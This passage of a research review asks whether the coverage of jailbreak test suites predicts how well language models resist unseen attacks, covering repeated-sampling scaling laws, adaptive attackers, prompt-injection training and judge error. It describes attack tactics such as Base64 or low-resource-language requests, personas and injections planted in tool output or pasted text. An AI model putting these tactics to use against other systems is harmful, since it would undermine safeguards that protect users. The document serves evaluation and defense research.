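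From 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method, which estimates each request's probability of success separately, had an average error of 12.04 points, partly because it assigns a probability of zero to any request for which the first 100 tries all fail. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted values apply to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

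In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli challenged the power law itself. Under a power law, the exponent for the share of unbroken requests settles at a constant value as tries increase, but in Biroli's measurements it kept rising, from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. With an exponent of 0.1, 79% of unbroken requests survive a tenfold increase in tries, but with an exponent of 2, only 1% do. A power law fitted to a small number of tries can therefore badly underestimate how many requests will eventually break. Biroli attributes the rising exponent to success probabilities that roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires.

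With more tries, the share of unbroken requests fell exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test set, whereas earlier work had treated it as a change in how the attack behaves. Once every request except the hardest is almost certain to have broken, the curve depends on that request alone. If it breaks with probability p on each try and the set has 400 requests, the expected unbroken share after N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ / 400. A larger test set delays the exponential fall, so the curve at large N depends on the size of the set as well as on the model.

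Biroli fitted a five-parameter formula to at most 100 variants per request and used it to predict results for up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' formula. The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing its text.

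The oracle was also weak. When people checked one model's responses, they considered only 14% of those flagged by the main judge model to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The formula extrapolated well with either judge's labels, so the evidence is better for the shape of the curve than for any particular success rate.

### Forecasting from small samples

Repeating each request shows how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts, but a released model also receives many more prompts than its developer tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest failure probability among a large number of prompts from a much smaller sample. They measured the failure probability q of each sampled prompt and extrapolated from the ten highest. Their method assumes that −log q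 for the worst prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 fails with probability one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then fail about 1.7% of the time, although a tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

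Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten, but some missed by far more, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

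Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave fairly accurate forecasts. Forecasts like these could warn a developer of future failures, but their errors are too large for certifying that a model is safe.

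Angell and colleagues also reported accurate predictions for unseen prompts. However, they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test group and a deployment group, so nearly all the unseen prompts were probably rewordings of requests that were also in the test group.

### When someone else chooses the prompts

The failure rate of a sampled distribution is well defined, and the zero-failure calculation gives an upper limit on it at a stated confidence level. The calculation needs neither a list of cells nor the uniformity assumption. The link with faults is also direct, because the tester counts failures rather than something that might predict them, although the count is only as accurate as the oracle.

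But the limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in that distribution, and F(x) the probability that the model fails on it. The tester has put a limit on

Σ D(x) × F(x).

An attacker who chooses prompts with probabilities A(x) instead succeeds on each try at the rate Σ A(x) × F(x). If no prompt is more than k times as likely under A as under D, this rate is still at most k times the tester's limit. For example, if the tester's limit is 0.3% and k is 10, the attacker's success rate is at most 3%. Once k exceeds about 333, the attacker's limit is above 100% and provides no information.

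Suppose the museum's chatbot gives out staff phone numbers only when someone asks for them in Base64-encoded French, and one in a million messages from ordinary visitors is such a request. A random sample of 1,000 messages will almost certainly contain none, and the tester will correctly conclude that the failure rate for visitors is below 0.3%. Someone who sends only such requests succeeds every time, so k is at least a million.

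Jones and colleagues say that they did not study differences between the test and deployment distributions, and that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. A tester can reduce k for known attacks by mixing them into the sampled distribution. But if the sampler never generates a certain kind of jailbreak, D(x) is zero for those prompts, and no finite k is large enough.

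## Whether coverage predicts resistance to unseen jailbreaks

Attacks that a sampler never generates include *unseen jailbreaks*, meaning jailbreaks of a kind absent from both the model's training and the test suite. People who recommend broad test suites as protection against them may be making any of three claims:

- A broader suite finds more of the failures a model has now.
- Training on a broader range of attacks makes a model harder to break.
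- A suite's coverage score, together with the model's results on that suite, predicts how often later attacks will succeed.

Only the last claim is about prediction, and it can be false even if the other two are true. Suppose testers try the museum's chatbot in 20 languages instead of one and discover that it gives out staff phone numbers in French. The developer can train the model to stop doing this, but can't infer from the discovery or the fix how likely someone is to succeed next month with a trick that has nothing to do with language.

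The evidence on whether broader test suites find more failures is mixed. The CheckList experiment and Wan and Wang's results with covering arrays support the claim, but Sorokin and colleagues found little benefit from coverage.

### Training on a broader range of attacks

Some developers train models on known attacks in the hope that a diverse set will also teach resistance to unseen ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that several published defences rely on this premise. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for it in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They broke known jailbreaks down into recurring tactics, which they call skills, such as presenting a request as academic work. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, on many combinations of these skills. Both models gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks and still answered most harmless requests.

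Dabas and colleagues conclude that both the range of skills and the number of examples in the training data affect resistance to unseen attacks. Damianakis and Psounis, describing the same result, say that resistance improved with skill coverage when the size of the training set stayed the same.

Narrow training can also make a model more vulnerable to unseen attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment on prompt injections against AI agents by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a standard set of fixed attacks plus new ones from an attacking model rewarded for success. The attacking model had converged on two templates. After the training, the success rate of InjecAgent, a family of attacks absent from the training data, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

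That rise occurred in a single family of attacks. The average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an attacker that adapted to the model fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The narrow training therefore helped on average, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. The experiment had no comparison group trained on the same number of more varied attacks, so it can't show that the clustering caused the rise.

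He and colleagues later built a defence that rewards the attacking model for variety and trains the defending model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. Variety may explain only part of this result, because in the earlier experiment, adding the reasoning to the narrow training had already cut the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.19%.

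Training a model against one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in the output of software tools made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

So breadth in training probably helps. But a developer who trains on a test suite can no longer use the results on that suite, or on similar suites, to predict how the model will handle new attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model, for example, resisted nearly all the held-out prompts, but a new search of the same grid still found prompts that jailbroke it.

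### The argument for prediction

An argument from good test results to resistance against unseen jailbreaks needs four premises:

1. The cells capture the ways in which models fail.
2. Inputs in the same cell fail alike, which is the uniformity assumption.
3. New attacks fall into existing cells.
4. The results survive an attacker who adapts to the model.

If all four premises held exactly, a model that passed one test in every cell would resist any new jailbreak, because the jailbreak would belong to a cell the suite had tested and the model would resist it just as it resisted the test. If the premises held only approximately, coverage might still give a useful forecast.

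Even then, a forecast can go badly wrong if the suite misses a single cell. Let R(c) be the model's *resistance* in cell c, meaning the share of attempts it withstands when a determined attacker uses only attacks from that cell. An attacker who may choose any cell will choose the weakest, so the model's overall resistance is the lowest R(c). As Damianakis and Psounis point out, a tester who tries only some of the cells can overstate this figure but can't understate it:

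lowest R(c) among tested cells ≥ lowest R(c) among all cells.

The inequality holds because adding numbers to a list can lower its minimum but never raise it. Suppose the museum's chatbot has a resistance of 0.98 to plain English requests, 0.95 to requests with typos and 0.40 to requests in Base64. A tester who tries only plain English and typos covers two thirds of the cells and reports 0.95, but the true minimum is 0.40. If the resistance to Base64 were 0.97 instead, 0.95 would be correct, but the tester would still report the same coverage score and the same results.

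Testers also need to search each cell thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. On a set of tasks involving software tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. It withstood only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also use that technique, so with a perfect search the model would have withstood it in at most 36% of scenarios.

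### Whether the cells match the ways models fail

Wei and colleagues' RACC score rose when a test suite of fixed size drew on more categories of harm, which is some evidence that the categories capture real differences. But the categories of harm in a grid describe only the content requested, and a jailbreak may work because of how the request is made.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a collection of prompt injections from a competition, shows that attacks can be grouped in very different ways. One clustering algorithm, which assigns every prompt to a group, divided the collection into 500 clusters, and the 20 largest held only 1,000 to 3,000 prompts each. Another algorithm, which may leave prompts out, found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts unclustered. A language model then sorted successful attacks from the competition's second phase into 12 families. A tester could therefore choose 12, 198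 or 500 cells for attacks from the same competition, and each choice would give a different coverage score. The unclustered prompts are not necessarily new kinds of attack, since a prompt may use a familiar tactic in unusual words.

Distance between texts is a poor guide to differences in tactics. *PIPETTE* (2026) warns that rewarding an attacking model for textual variety does not necessarily make it cover distinct strategies. For example, two prompts can claim in different words that the user's task is already finished. A single attack can also belong in several cells at once. Damianakis and Psounis report that the median attack template in existing collections combines three techniques from two broad classes.

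Measurements inside the model have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a score that uses a model's internal activity to detect harmful intent can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones very well and still rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. The pattern appeared across several models, kinds of attack and judges. Coverage of hidden states could have the same problem, because the regions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones may not be the regions where refusals fail.

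### Whether inputs in a cell fail alike

The uniformity assumption looks weak because it failed in most of the cells that Moshood and colleagues could check. More recent results show that even a cell with a single prompt may not be uniform.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. The model complied with none on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge model found at least one successful response for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the judge may have overcounted, but one refusal was clearly weak evidence of how the model would next respond to the same request.

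Broader cells vary even more. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection through a web browser, which might be one cell in a typical grid. The tests used 129 simulated environments that the models had never met in training, with ten attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded. If every environment had been equally vulnerable, at least one of ten independent attempts would have succeeded in

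1 − (1 − 0.297)¹⁰ = 97%

of them. Attacks actually succeeded in 71 of the 129 environments, or 55%. The other 58 withstood all ten attempts, so a tester who tried only one environment could have reached either conclusion about the whole category. With the safeguards switched on, no attack on this model succeeded.

Prediction needs only similar failure rates, not identical results. But estimating a rate takes many tests per cell, and a coverage score that counts a cell as covered after one test doesn't show how many the tester ran.

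### Whether new attacks fall into old cells

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* makes the strongest case that coverage predicts resistance to unseen jailbreaks. Dabas and colleagues propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. They collected 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline compared original requests with their jailbreak versions and extracted 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates.

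To compress these, the researchers used *dictionary learning*, which looks for a small set of building blocks, or primitives, that can reproduce a large set of items. He and colleagues, who adopted the approach for prompt injections, spell out the calculation in their version. An embedding model turns the description of each skill into a list of numbers, x. The primitives are also lists of numbers, which form the columns of a table V. The program looks for weights z that minimise

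½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is small when the weighted primitives add up to nearly x. The second term is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it penalises explanations that use many primitives. For example, a message telling the museum's chatbot to take part in a training exercise for new staff might combine a primitive for claiming authority with one for educational framing.

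The dictionary in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* has about 397 primitives, each with a readable name and description. To test it on unseen attacks, the researchers built it from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to reconstruct the skills in attacks published afterwards. On average, a new skill needed only about five to seven primitives. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating of how fully the primitives explained each new skill rose as the dictionary was built from more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4.

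This is good evidence that attacks in the research literature reuse old ideas. The date split matters because it ensures that the dictionary isn't built from the attacks it is used to explain. But reconstruction falls short of prediction in three ways.

Explaining an attack after seeing it is much easier than anticipating it. There are about 80 billion ways to choose 5 primitives out of 397, so a test suite could use every primitive and still miss the combination that works. A model that resists two tactics separately may also fail when someone combines them, as Wan and Wang found with altered pictures and questions.

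The rating also measures how closely a new jailbreak resembles earlier ones, which doesn't show whether a model will resist it. A new jailbreak made entirely of familiar skills can score 5 and still succeed against a model that passed tests of each skill. Finally, the researchers studied published papers, whose authors read and build on one another's work. Attackers who don't publish may be more original, or may put in less effort.

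Automated search may not fill the gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find attacks, which produced varied and successful ones, but notes that people may find classes of attack that the model missed. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red narrowed to a small class of strategies when it trained against only one defending model.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the share of new attacks that fall outside the tested cells. Call that share u. If attacks inside the tested cells succeed at rate r and attacks outside them succeed at rate s, the overall success rate is

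(1 − u) × r + u × s.

If r is 1%, u is 20% and the tester knows nothing about s, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. A coverage score measures only the share of *listed* cells that the suite has reached, so even at 100% coverage u could have any value, depending on what attackers invent.

### Whether results survive an attacker who adapts

The attacks in a fixed test suite were written before seeing how the model under test responds. A real attacker can watch the model refuse, change the prompt and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

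He et al. measured the same gap for prompt injections by comparing the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but they ran the adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run, on a subset of 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

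Developers now say much the same about their own tests. Anthropic warns in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Google DeepMind tests Gemini with an attacking system that it rewards for finding new techniques rather than new wordings.

A suite of fixed attacks could still be useful if it ranked models correctly, even if its success rates were all too low, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Some of the defences that looked strongest against the fixed attacks in He and colleagues' study failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. Combining the two kinds of test ranked the models differently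 from either kind alone.

The premise could still hold for some suites. A tester can define each cell as a technique and run an adaptive attacker in each one, as AutoPI does. The coverage score then shows which cells the attacker searched, and the result depends on how many attempts it had.

### Which success rate to predict

A prediction also needs a definite outcome, and attack success rates vary greatly with how researchers calculate them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A comparison needs *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the two rates are meant to measure the same thing, and *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate measures it accurately.

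One of their examples compares two attack methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from generating 392 responses per request and selecting the best, while the 31% came from judging only one response per request. Even a request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged successful. The earlier study reported an 88% success rate on that model for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, but it used a different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless. Of ten requests in a category on political activity, there was only one where complying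 would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy.

Judges introduce errors that can differ from model to model. If a judge detects a share *d* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *w* of failures as successes, then on average

reported rate = d × true rate + w × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which jailbreaks have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge has the same accuracy, 80%. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful jailbreaks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A coverage score that correctly predicted equal vulnerability would appear to be wrong.

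Nguyen and colleagues found a far larger discrepancy in practice. They translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate across three models was 96.0% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model checked whether the response answered the request. They also read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

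The number and arrangement of attempts also affected which attack did better. On the same model, an attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses fictional scenes by 32 percentage points under one setup and trailed it by 50 under another. Predicting the success of later attacks therefore requires fixing the requests, the number of attempts and the judge in advance.

### The nearest existing evidence

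No published study appears to have correlated a test suite's coverage score with the success of held-out jailbreaks across several language models. The 2019 and 2020 critiques of neuron coverage studied small networks. Zhou and colleagues tested whether coverage could guide a search for jailbreaks on one language model, rather than whether it predicts resistance to unseen ones. Three other studies come closer, but each predicts something other than the success of held-out jailbreaks.

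In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks from its responses to a small number of prompts. They collected the responses of 79 models to 2,622 prompts and mapped the models so that those with similar responses were close together. They repeatedly split the models at random, giving the methods the jailbreak success rates of 50 models and testing their predictions for the other 29. With 50 prompts per new model, the best methods scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where random guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect identification would score 1. Responses to harmless prompts were also useful for predicting vulnerability.

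This is an impressive saving, and it shows that vulnerabilities to different known attacks are related. But the success rates came from the same pool of attacks as the prompts. To predict a new model's vulnerability to a category of attack, the method needs other models' results on that category, and there are no such results for an attack that doesn't yet exist. The researchers also varied the number of prompts without measuring coverage.

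Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open models. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave the ten responses. They then checked how well strength on one model predicted success on another.

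The researchers also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For 10,000 everyday prompts, they found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours among each model's hidden states, then calculated the share of neighbour links the two models had in common. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all highly similar pairs, while results for less similar pairs varied. Greater similarity also seems to cause better transfer. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them.

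Transfer also depended on the kind of attack. The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks in which the model adopts a persona transferred far more often than those that use ciphers. A tester can therefore trust old results more for some cells than for others. Results from newer models also show that transfer has limits. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), persuasion attacks succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. All these cases involved known attacks on new models, whereas an unseen jailbreak is a new attack on a model the developer has already tested.

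Work by He and colleagues comes closest to comparing a coverage-like score with results on held-out attacks. They ran their attacking model with and without a reward for variety, and divided each run into phases. For each phase, they scored how well a fixed dictionary of known strategies explained the attacks, with a lower score meaning that the attacks differed more from known strategies. They then trained a new defending model on that phase's attacks and tested it against a held-out family of attacks called ChatInject.

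| Run | Dictionary score, first to last phase | Held-out attack success, first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Without the variety reward | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| With the variety reward | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

Within each run, the score and the held-out success rate moved in the same direction, but across the two runs the score predicted the success rate poorly. The first phases had nearly equal scores, 0.797 and 0.777, but success rates of 20% and 50%. Scores of 0.797 and 0.659 both came with a success rate of 20%. This comparison used one defending model and one held-out family, and the score described the attacks used for training, not the coverage of a test suite.

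### An experiment that would decide it

Running one suite on many models can't settle the question. A score that depends only on the prompts would be the same for every model, so it couldn't correlate with anything. Researchers would need many suites with different scores, many models, and attacks from after the date when both were complete. The numbers below are only illustrative:

1. Choose a cutoff date and collect 40 models whose training ended before it.
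2. Build 200 suites of 500 prompts each from attacks published before the cutoff. Give them a wide range of coverage scores, and include some suites chosen at random.
3. Run every suite on every model and record the failure rates.
4. Measure how often later kinds of attack succeed against each model, using the same requests, number of tries and judge throughout. Include people or programs that adapt their attacks to each model.
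5. For each suite, calculate the rank correlation between the models' failure rates on the suite and their failure rates against the later attacks. Then check whether suites with higher coverage have higher correlations.

Suppose suites with 90% coverage have an average correlation of 0.7, while suites with 40% coverage and random suites both average 0.4. Coverage would then have predictive value beyond the number of prompts. If all three groups averaged 0.5, coverage would have no such value. Chen and colleagues' objection to fixing suite size applies here too, so the researchers should repeat the comparison at several sizes.

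Newer models may resist almost every attack better than older ones, so even a poor suite could rank them correctly. The researchers should check whether coverage improves on a forecast from simple facts such as a model's developer and release date. They should also measure how far each suite's failure rate is from the success rate of later jailbreaks, because the developer of a single model needs to know how often jailbreaks will succeed, which a ranking doesn't show.

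The number of later attack families limits the precision of the experiment more than the number of prompts does. A thousand prompts from each of five new families still provide only five examples of a new kind of attack. Repeating the experiment with several cutoff dates would help, and the dated attacks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* could supply some of the data. Helm and colleagues' division of models into groups of 50 and 29 suggests a further safeguard, which is to fit the relationship between coverage and prediction on one group of models and test it on the other.

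The researchers should publish their list of cells before the cutoff, so that nobody can add a cell after seeing a new attack. They could then measure u, the share of later attacks that fall outside the list, and report the results for those attacks separately. Coverage might predict success well for new versions of old tactics but not at all for other attacks. In that case, a developer could use the coverage score to forecast the threat from familiar tactics, but would need another way to estimate the threat from new ones.
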